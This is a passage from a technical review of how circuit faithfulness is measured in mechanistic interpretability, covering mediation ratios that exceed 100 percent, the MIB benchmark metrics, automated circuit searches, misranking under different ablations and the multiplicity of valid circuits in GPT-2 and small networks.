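where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the sentences with the highest ratios tend to have the smallest effects. The two methods agree if the ratio is unrelated to the size of the effect.

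With 24 sentences of each type, a single sentence could produce a score like 3.48. If the other 23 had a ratio of exactly 1, the last would need a ratio of about 60. That could happen if the full model moved the logit difference by 0.02 and the circuit moved it by 1.2. A few prompts in the names task scored even higher.

This is only a possibility, because Hanna and Mueller's code may not calculate the score exactly as the printed formula does, and the missing features could explain the whole overshoot. The uneven approach to 1 doesn't distinguish the explanations, because once the circuit contains every feature, the ratio is 1 for every sentence and both averages are 1. Recalculating the score as a ratio of means would help, because if it stayed near 3.48, a few sentences with tiny denominators could not be responsible.

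The ratio of means is much more stable, but it can still hide large errors on individual sentences, as the names circuit's 87 percent can. Reporting the average size of the error in logits would reveal them.

### An agent step that carries 133 percent

An AI agent reaches a decision through a series of steps, such as searching documents, calling other software and asking a language model to judge the results. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) asks what records someone would need to work out afterwards which step caused a decision. The paper is a single-author draft, and its numbers come from a small constructed chain of steps and other synthetic data. Mahale planned an experiment on a live system but has not run it.

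In the chain, a retrieval step returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. A later executing step copies the retrieval's value 90 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. In the example with opposing effects, the outcome is

outcome = 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × execution

On the recorded run, both steps are 1 and the outcome is −0.6. Mahale measures the retrieval's effect by redrawing its value many times and comparing the average outcome with −0.6. The later steps reuse their original random numbers. If they drew new ones, their decisions could change by chance, and in this kind of chain an earlier step with no influence on the outcome would appear to have the same total effect as the retrieval.

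The three effects are then easy to calculate:

1. For the total effect, the executing step responds to the new retrieval. With the recorded random number, it copies it. Half of the redraws give two 1s and an outcome of −0.6, and half give two 0s and an outcome of 0. The average is −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30.
2. For the direct effect, the executing step stays at 1. Half of the redraws give −0.6 and half give −0.8. The average is −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10.
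3. The mediated effect is the difference between them, 0.30 − (−0.10), or +0.40.

The proportion mediated is 0.40/0.30, or four thirds. Simulated runs gave the same ratio to four decimal places, so the estimates are accurate, but 133 percent can't be a share of the effect. Mahale compares this with a retrieved document that supports approval directly but causes a later check to raise a flag. Such cases may be common in agents with a checking stage, but the draft has no data on their frequency.

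Mahale had originally planned to rank steps by the size of the mediated effect divided by the size of the total effect, in order to find the steps that work mainly through later ones. A step that works only through later steps has no direct effect and scores exactly 100 percent. If a step's direct effect opposes its total effect, the mediated effect has to be as large as the other two combined:

|mediated| / |total| = 1 + |direct| / |total|

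This proportion is always more than 100 percent, so a partly cancelling step ranks above a pure mediator. To see how misleading the ranking is, we can vary w, the weight of the direct route, in the outcome w × retrieval − (1 − w) × execution.

| w | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total effect | Mediated ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.500 | +0.500 | 100% |
| 0.2 | −0.100 | +0.400 | +0.300 | 133% |
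| 0.45 | −0.225 | +0.275 | +0.050 | 550% |
| 0.5 | −0.250 | +0.250 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.8 | −0.400 | +0.100 | −0.300 | −33% |

The mediated effect falls by almost half from the first row to the third, while its share of the total effect rises from 100 to 550 percent. In the last row, a ranking that ignores signs would list the share as 33 percent, which looks ordinary even though the two routes oppose each other.

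The direct effects in these examples also depend on an unusual situation. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, the executing step would stay at 1 only one time in ten without intervention. Mahale recommends reporting this probability and, when it is small, not treating the mediated effect as a precise value.

### When an exact zero hides an active step

In Mahale's original chain, both routes push the outcome in the same direction:

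outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × execution

On about one run in ten, the executing step takes the opposite value from the retrieval, so one is 1 and the other is 0. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval's total effect on such a run is zero because its direct effect and its effect through the executing step cancel. Redrawing the retrieval while holding the executing step fixed still changes the outcome by 0.25 on average.

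Repeating the measurement won't remove the zero, because noise doesn't cause it. In one set of 300 simulated runs, 18 had this cancellation, and all 18 had a total effect of zero. When Mahale gave the two routes unequal weights, no exact zeros occurred. A step that cannot influence the outcome always has a total effect of zero under this method, but a step with a total effect of zero may still influence the outcome.

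A zero can also arise because redrawing a step changes nothing. If the executing step always copies the retrieval, a redraw gives the same action every time, so its total and direct effects both come out as zero, even though forcing a different action would change the outcome. Mahale therefore suggests reporting how often the redraw changed the action, since an experiment where it never did has not tested the step.

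Studies of people raise a similar problem. *Number of children and maternal mental health*, a study of Chinese mothers, found no significant association between the two among employed mothers, but it did find indirect effects through family conflict. It argues that when the total effect is not significant, researchers should ask why instead of stopping there. The proportion mediated can't help answer that question, because its denominator, the total effect, is close to zero. The direct and indirect effects can still be informative if the causal assumptions behind them hold.

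### Reporting effects that cancel

The table applies several ways of handling opposing effects to two of the agent steps above.

| Method | Direct −0.10, mediated +0.40 | Direct −0.40, mediated +0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 133% | −33% |
| Report both effects | −0.10 and +0.40 | −0.40 and +0.10 |
| Exclude and count | No share, one exclusion | No share, one exclusion |
| Clamp and count | 100%, one violation | 0%, one violation |
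| Divide by the sum of the sizes | 80% | 20% |

Reporting both the direct and indirect effects follows from MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood's account, in which the opposite signs are a finding about how the cause works. A reader can add the two effects to get the total and see which route is stronger. But this leaves no single number for ranking a hundred steps or comparing two studies that measured their outcomes in different units.

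Mahale chose exclusion, allowing a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. The second condition excludes the step in the right-hand column, which would pass a check of signs alone. Steps with almost no total effect also get no share, but Mahale counts them separately so that they don't inflate the rate of suppression. In a test on artificial data, excluding 80 of 240 steps raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855. All 80 were inactive steps that earlier code had given a share of zero, so the choice of rule can matter even when no effects oppose each other.

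Every share the rule keeps is between 0 and 100 percent, and the exclusion rate shows how often the ratio failed. But the ranking omits steps with opposing effects, such as a document that supports approval and also triggers a warning, and an investigator may need to see those steps most. The rule can also miss opposition within a route. If the mediated effect is +5 through one later step and −4 through another, and the direct effect is +1, the total effect is 2 and the share is 50 percent, so the rule does not exclude it.

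Clamping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, clamp their mediation ratios and record the fraction that needed it. They studied networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. For each layer of the compressing part, they measured how far a change in the input moved the compressed numbers, then froze the layer at its original activations and measured how far they still moved:

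mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

Clamping keeps every case in the analysis, but it gives the step with 133 percent the same score as a pure mediator. Mahale rejects clamping for this reason. The count of violations shows how many values clamping changed, but not by how much, so values of 101 and 550 percent count equally.

Roy and colleagues found no violations in 75 trained networks. They attribute this to the networks behaving almost linearly, and state that a perfectly linear model always gives a ratio between 0 and 1. This is not true when the paths oppose each other. Suppose a linear model has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect of −2. The total effect is 1 and the remaining effect is 3, so the ratio is −2. A violation therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is nonlinear.

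Their formula also misses some cases of suppression. It measures effects as distances, which are never negative, so the ratio can never exceed 1. For the step with a direct effect of −0.10 and a total effect of +0.30, it would give (0.30 − 0.10)/0.30, or 67 percent, instead of 133 percent, and the step would not be counted as a violation.

The simpler explanation for the absence of violations in Roy and colleagues' data is that the layers form a single chain with no way around any of them, so freezing one blocks the whole effect, even if the chain is highly nonlinear. They also give this explanation for why all the ratios were close to 1. Because the chain has only one path, their experiment did not test how well clamping handles opposing paths.

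In a footnote to their 1975 paper, Alwin and Hauser suggested another solution, expressing each component as a proportion of the sum of the components' absolute values. For the agent step this gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 80 percent. Across the table of weights above, the proportion would fall from 100 to 80, 55, 50 and 20 percent as the direct route gained weight, so the ranking would make sense again. The proportion is also defined when the total effect is zero.

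This version is no longer a share of the total effect. It would also give 80 percent if the direct effect were +0.10, so it does not show whether the routes oppose each other. In a neural network, it also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. An attention head that contributes +1 may consist of features that contribute +3 and −2. Counting those features separately adds 5 to the denominator instead of 1, which lowers every other component's share even though the network has not changed.

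### The benchmark's two metrics

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods of finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarises the results in two ways. Writing f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction k of the network's connections, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the two metrics as

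performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A higher performance ratio is better, and the best possible distance is 0. In practice, the benchmark approximates both areas from a few sizes.

At a single size, Pythia-70m's "signed the bill" circuit would contribute 3.48 to the performance ratio and 2.48 to the distance. Its "knew the song" circuit would contribute 0.20 and 0.80. The circuit that overshoots therefore scores better on the performance ratio, while the one that recovers only a fifth of the effect scores better on the distance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends the performance ratio for finding the components that help a model do a task well. It recommends the distance for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted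 behaviour.

The order in which a method adds components affects both metrics. The table uses two made-up networks with four components each and, for simplicity, averages over the four circuit sizes.

| Contributions, in the order added | Scores as the circuit grows | Average score | Average distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −4, +3, −2 | 250, 50, 200, 100% | 150% | 75 points |
| +5, +3, −2, −4 | 250, 400, 300, 100% | 263% | 163 points |
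| −4, +3, +2, +1 | −200, −50, 50, 100% | −25% | 125 points |
| +3, +2, +1, −4 | 150, 250, 300, 100% | 200% | 100 points |

The first two rows show the same network. Adding the helpful components before the opposing ones improves the performance ratio but makes the distance worse. The distance is more useful here for a researcher who wants to know how the model works, because leaving out the opposing components increases it.

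In the second network, shown in the last two rows, the strongest component opposes the answer. A method that correctly ranks it first gets a worse distance than one that ranks it last. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to the distance for this reason and puts the distance results in an appendix. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank components by importance. But if the aim is to find a small circuit that behaves like the model, a circuit with only the opposing component should score badly, because it does the opposite of what the model does.

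The distance also discards the direction of the error, so scores of 20 and 180 percent count equally, although the first circuit is too weak and the second too strong. Both metrics are built from ratios, so they remain unstable when the full model and the stripped network score almost the same. Reporting the circuit's and the full model's logit differences alongside the metrics would reveal both problems.

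## Choosing circuits by their score, and when the worse circuit wins

Many circuits now come from automated searches that use the faithfulness score, or an estimate of it, to decide what to keep. A high score is then weaker evidence that the circuit matches the model well. The best-scoring of many possible circuits may score well for other reasons, just as the top mark among a hundred exam papers is probably due partly to luck.

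### How an automated search works

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. One search method, ACDC, goes through them one at a time, ablates each, and deletes it for good if the output barely changes. This is slow because every test needs its own run of the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope

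The slope is how fast the task score changes with the receiving component's input. Computing every slope takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass through the network.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Corrupting the activation lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. With enough points, the average here is one third, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 3, gives the correct effect of 1.

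The search then ranks the connections by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so that connections that work against the right answer can also be kept. It keeps the top ones and removes any that no longer lead anywhere. The researcher either fixes the circuit's size in advance or adds connections until the score reaches a target. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a baseline-corrected score of at least 85 percent with 1 to 2 percent of the connections.

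### Faithfulness against overlap

Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a better test of a search than how much its circuits overlap with ones worked out by hand. EAP recovers most of the components of hand-made circuits, yet on the names task its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness score of about 60 percent, while circuits based on actual patching soon passed 80 percent.

EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet") were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods ranked the connection from the input to the first MLP highly, and the circuit hardly works without it. A measure of overlap would give this connection the same weight as any other in the circuit.

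Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. One task was to name the country of a capital city, and another was to name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". Of all the components in these two tasks' circuits, 58 percent were in both. The category circuit scored 61 percent on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 20 percent on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between overlap and faithfulness, but moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

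*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which speeds up ACDC, still follows the older practice. It uses "faithfulness" to mean how well a search separates the connections of a published circuit from all the others, though an appendix adds a second measure.

These comparisons support using faithfulness to detect large omissions, since the gaps are 20 points or more. A search that stops at a precise target, or picks the best of thirty similar circuits, relies on much smaller differences. On the category task, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, while the circuits based on actual patching were not fully faithful. Hanna and colleagues therefore suspected that the EAP-IG circuit had left out important components with negative effects.

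### Stopping at 100 percent

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. A prompt might contain a problem in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the calculation 5 + 8 = 16, and a question about whether the reasoning is valid. The clean prompts contain a mistake and the corrupted ones do not. The outcome is the logit difference between answers such as "invalid" and "valid".

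For each of eight wordings, they ranked the connections with EAP on 5,000 pairs of prompts and used another 1,000 pairs to choose the circuit's size. They started with the top 100 connections, added 20 at a time, and stopped when the score first fell between 99 and 101 percent. The resulting circuits had between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

The near-perfect scores follow from the stopping rule, so the finding is how few connections it took to reach them. But a search can reach 100 percent early because its errors cancel out. The table shows a search adding the six connections of an invented network in order of size.

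| Connections kept | Contribution of the latest | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 5 | 125% |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | +2 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | +1 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | +1 | 4 | 100% |

The rule stops at three connections. The other three contribute −2, +1 and +1. These sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 4, which equals the whole network's logit difference. Adding one more connection would have shown that the score was not stable.

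A narrow window is also easier to hit when the search checks many sizes. If the score at each size were drawn independently and uniformly from 80 to 120 percent, each check would have a 1 in 20 chance of landing between 99 and 101. Forty checks would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Real scores at neighbouring sizes are similar, so the true chance is different, but the first score inside the window can still be a coincidence.

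Errors can cancel across prompts too, as they may in the names circuit, because this score averages the percentages for single prompts.

Bertolazzi and colleagues have evidence that their results are not all coincidence. They looked for connections that appeared in several of the eight circuits. In one model, for mistakes in the final answer, only 53 connections appeared in all eight, and these alone scored close to 100 percent on average across the wordings. A cancellation specific to one wording probably would not produce this result, although they also used the score to decide how many of the eight circuits a connection had to appear in.

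They also identified attention heads that compare the digits in the calculation with those in the final answer. If both contain the same wrong number, the models usually miss the mistake. Patching two to six of these heads significantly improved the models' accuracy on such prompts. However, the researchers multiplied the patched attention weights by more than three, so the experiment is better evidence that the heads can change the model's verdict than that they normally determine it.

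### Pairs of circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the faithfulness score picks out the better of two circuits. Four of their 14 tasks involve pretrained language models with published circuits: the names task, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a set of small networks with known mechanisms. The two circuits in each pair were the same size, so neither could do worse just by being smaller.

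Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to every possible answer:

faithfulness = −average of Σ p(model) × ln[p(model) / p(circuit)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so the best possible score is 0.

Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by counting how often each circuit's top answer matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, even when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid year. They always ablated by resampling in this test, whatever ablation the faithfulness score used. They call it misranking when the circuit that does worse on the new prompts has the higher faithfulness score.

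They first made variants of the published circuits by swapping out anything from a single connection or head to three quarters of them, and compared these variants with one another. They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method found. One of the four, Edge-SP, trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked in the pretrained models.

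| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, names task | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

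For the edited Greater-Than circuits, choosing by the zero-ablation score was less accurate than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the better one, on average. Under resampling, the four search methods had misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent in the pretrained models and 2.5 to 16.2 percent in the InterpBench networks.

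### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs come from ablated connections. A circuit can get a high score because it is robust to these altered inputs, even if it reproduces the model less well than a lower-scoring circuit.

Changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose a network's logit difference is 3xu + x, where x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and u is a signal that is 1 on every prompt. Circuit A keeps the 3xu route but not the source of u, while circuit B keeps only the route that adds x. The full network's logit difference on the clean prompt is 4.

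| Ablation | Value of u | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A wins under resampling because every other prompt supplies the same u. Zeroing u switches A off, so B wins.

To test the explanation on real circuits, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each pair, the wrong circuit had the better score on two separate sets of prompts, and the circuits differed by at least half a percentage point on the check. Without changing either circuit, they then restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random subsets, each containing 5 to 80 percent of the restorable groups of connections. They counted a success if a subset that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on the other.

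They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original ablation was resampling. In 60 cases, a subset at the 5 percent level was enough, which typically meant restoring 17 connections into a single component. The rankings therefore depended on small parts of the surroundings.

The figure of 96 is weaker evidence of how often distortion caused the error. If each subset had only a 10 percent chance of flipping the ranking, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed in 99.5 percent of cases. Checking a subset on new prompts guards against results peculiar to the original prompts, but not against subsets that flip the ranking by chance. A natural control would repeat the procedure on correctly ranked pairs and measure how often restoring connections makes the ranking wrong, but the main text reports no such test. If that happened nearly as often, the experiment would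 show that restoring connections can easily flip a ranking in either direction.

### Whether the better circuit is really better

The check used to identify the better circuit also depends on the ablation method. Geng and colleagues always resampled, so a circuit that performs well with resampled inputs has an advantage on the new prompts too. The 53.4 percent for Greater-Than therefore shows that scores under zero ablation disagree with performance under resampling. Someone could still defend zero ablation, since circuit A in the example does omit the source of u.

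The mechanisms of the InterpBench networks are known, so Geng and colleagues could compare each known circuit with edited versions of it. Under resampling, the score misranked 50 of 1,769 such pairs (3 percent), and the circuit it preferred was never as much as 5 percentage points worse on the check. Under zero ablation, it misranked 539 pairs (30 percent), and in 364 of these the preferred circuit was at least 5 points worse. The known circuits all matched the full network on at least 97 percent of answers, so the edited circuit must have been the worse one in those 364 pairs. This is strong evidence against choosing circuits by zero ablation in these networks, and it suggests that resampling is fairly good at recognising a correct circuit when one is available.

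Some misrankings may also be legitimate disagreements between measures, because matching the model's top answer and matching its probabilities are different aims. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 55 percent and "John" 45 percent. One circuit gives them 95 and 5 percent, and another 49 and 51. Only the first circuit has the same top answer as the model, but its KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.007 for the second. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings can differ, but different aims are a less plausible explanation when a circuit loses 25 points.

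Most of the losses among the search results were far smaller. Under resampling in the pretrained models, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points. In a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three resampled runs each). Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more, and those 36 were less than 1 percent of all the pairs compared. Many of the other reversals could be sampling error in the check, since Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they calculated these rates. Even the better circuit can match the model poorly. For Python documentation, the published circuit matched the model on only 34 percent of answers, and the best search method averaged 37 percent.

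Most circuit papers report percentages, and KL divergence is not a ratio, but Geng and colleagues also ranked circuits by their average logit difference. Dividing every circuit's average by the same full-model value, or first subtracting the same baseline from both, leaves the order unchanged as long as the denominator is positive. The results for logit difference therefore also apply to a faithfulness percentage that divides one average by another, if the researcher picks the circuit with the highest percentage. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4 percent of the pairs found by search in the pretrained models, compared with 18.0 percent for KL divergence.

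Choosing the circuit with the highest logit difference can also favor one that overshoots the model. On Greater-Than, all 30 circuits that ACDC found had a higher logit difference under resampling than the published circuit but did worse on the check. KL divergence ranked all 30 pairs correctly. Choosing the percentage closest to 100 would give yet another ranking, which Geng and colleagues did not test.

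### Circuits for a task the model does not do

A search can even produce a working circuit for something the model never does. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, then pruned them to get small circuits for narrow tasks. A later replication mostly confirmed that these circuits are smaller than those from ordinary models, and many of their parts looked easy to interpret. But the pruning selected for task performance, and several of the resulting circuits worked differently from the original model.

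In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. The replication changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate, though the real task needed only about ten nodes for a similar result. A network with 1,000 nodes has roughly 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30, so a good search may find one that does almost any simple task.

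Parts of a circuit can also change function when the rest of the network is removed. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. In the circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the original model it attended mainly to the name. A researcher who studied only the pruned network could therefore give a clear and detailed but incorrect account of how the model works.

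Some of these errors showed up on new prompts. In another task, each sentence contained two names, and the right pronoun matched the gender of the first. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The replication repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached a good score. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of these same-gender prompts right, so it could not have relied on the same shortcut.

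The final rescaling of the residual stream, one source of self-repair, also explains why some circuits are so small, because it amplifies the few contributions that remain after pruning. In the replication, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance when the rescaling was fixed at its values from the intact model. Fixing the rescaling improved performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

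### Ablating only part of the complement

One proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the complement, the connections outside the circuit, instead of all of it. If those connections don't matter, it should make no difference which of them a researcher ablates. In the six-connection example, the circuit with three connections scored 100 percent only because the other three cancelled. Ablating random subsets would reveal this cancellation, because ablating just the −2 gives a logit difference of 6, or 150 percent, and ablating just the two +1s gives 2, or 50 percent.

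A stricter, adversarial version searches for the subsets that do the most damage. Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's weights into simpler parts, have used random ablations and later adversarial ones. They require the search to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because choosing a different subset for each prompt could exploit random noise in that prompt and make even a good circuit fail.

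Partial ablation should also reduce context distortion, since more of the circuit's inputs keep their normal values. But the connections left intact may do some of the task themselves. If each of the six connections in the example had an even chance of staying on, an empty circuit would still recover half of the logit difference on average, so a score from partial ablation needs a baseline measured on an empty circuit with the same random ablations. Geng and colleagues raise the same problem with their restored signals, which could supply information that the circuit would not compute on its own. They regard isolating a circuit without distorting its inputs as an open problem.

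## One task, thousands of defensible analyses, and different circuits

Even a search that always found the best-scoring circuit would not identify the mechanism if many different circuits had the same perfect score. Researchers can count the circuits with perfect scores in a very small network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit in this network by deleting everything outside it, and found that 85 circuits still gave the right answers.

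They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A reading passed if each neuron's activation matched the output of its proposed gate, given the readings of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543.

There are so many partly because an activation can take many values and a gate's output only two, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. In a second XOR network, one neuron's activation was above 0.321 when neither input was on, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one was on, and below −0.003 when both were. With the higher cut-off the neuron signals "neither", and with the lower one it signals "not both". One circuit containing this neuron had 24 readings. In half of them, this neuron is labelled "not both" and the one beside it "neither", and in the other half the labels are swapped.

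Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms in the first network, and both passed, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons to intermediate results.

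This test is much stricter. In the second network, 114,230 readings matched the activations, but only 12 assignments passed the copying test. Those 12 belonged to four formulas. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same rule with the gates' 0s and 1s exchanged, and they use the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step. So in this network the test nearly identified the algorithm but did not settle its location, because two neurons both signalled "at least one".

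The number of circuits can also overstate how much they differ. If six connections don't affect the answer, each can be included or left out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits around a single core. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments that passed the copying test from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced both numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

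Any of several explanations may be enough for a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network, and Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that all of them are useless. But a perfect score can't justify the claim that one of them is the mechanism.

### Two GPT-2 circuits with 4 percent in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask that selects which connections to keep and penalised it for reusing connections from earlier circuits. For the names task in GPT-2 small, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. When they zeroed all other connections, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all those in either circuit. Two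 random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

In 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in random starting points, 20 connections did. In both cases, the circuits chose the right name more than 99 percent of the time on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task and not *the* mechanism.

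Part of this variety arises because accuracy only requires the right name to be ahead, by any margin. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and scored circuits only on the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent. That figure rose to 34 percent when they instead required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter score therefore excludes some of the alternatives but still leaves more than one.

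They also found a circuit of just three connections that chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to attention head 10.7, and from there to the output. This is surprising because 10.7 is the negative head that normally *lowers* the right name's logit. Zeroing the inputs that determine where the head attends probably makes it attend equally to every word. It would then suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. If so, this circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

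### How often the conclusion changes

Searching for different circuits shows that they exist, but not how often ordinary researchers would disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026), who also wrote the draft on agents' decisions, tried to measure this with a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and see how much the conclusion varies. Mahale was concerned with regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst with the same software would report an incompatible one.

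The study again used GPT-2 small and the names task. Every option came from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the search optimises | 7 |
| How to ablate | 7 |
| Which corrupted prompts to use | 4 |
| How to score a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Only five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and prompts, and 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses. Every analysis that used one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced one.

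A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement saying whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over the statements. If six of ten analyses give "early" and four give "late", the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 53 percent. Nine different statements occurred, so the highest possible rate is about 89 percent.

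To see what would happen if everybody agreed on one choice, Mahale counted only pairs of analyses that made that choice the same way.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same way of scoring the circuit | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

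Mahale committed to the plan publicly before running the main analysis. Its loosest standard required at least 80 percent of analyses to give the same statement. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 percent of analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5 percent.

Those two statements, which Mahale describes as contradictory, may both be correct if they describe circuits of different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. The ten strongest connections could be close to the output while most of the strongest 10,000 are in early layers.

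Size also explains most of the low median overlap between circuits, which is only 4 percent. A circuit with 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1 percent with one that has 10,000, even if it lies entirely inside the larger one. According to Mahale's counts for each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47 percent of pairs, so those pairs can't overlap by more than 4 percent. The median would therefore be close to 4 percent even if many of the smaller circuits were parts of the larger ones.

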